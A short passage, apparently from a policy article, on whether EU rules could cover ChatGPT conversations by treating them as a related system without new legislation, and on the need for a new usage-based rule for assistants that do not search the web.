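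Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. For ChatGPT, the quickest improvement would be for the Commission to say that conversations count as a related system, which requires no new legislation. OpenAI could challenge that interpretation in court, and it still wouldn't cover assistants that never search the web. The EU would need a new rule for those, based on how many people use an assistant and what they use it for.
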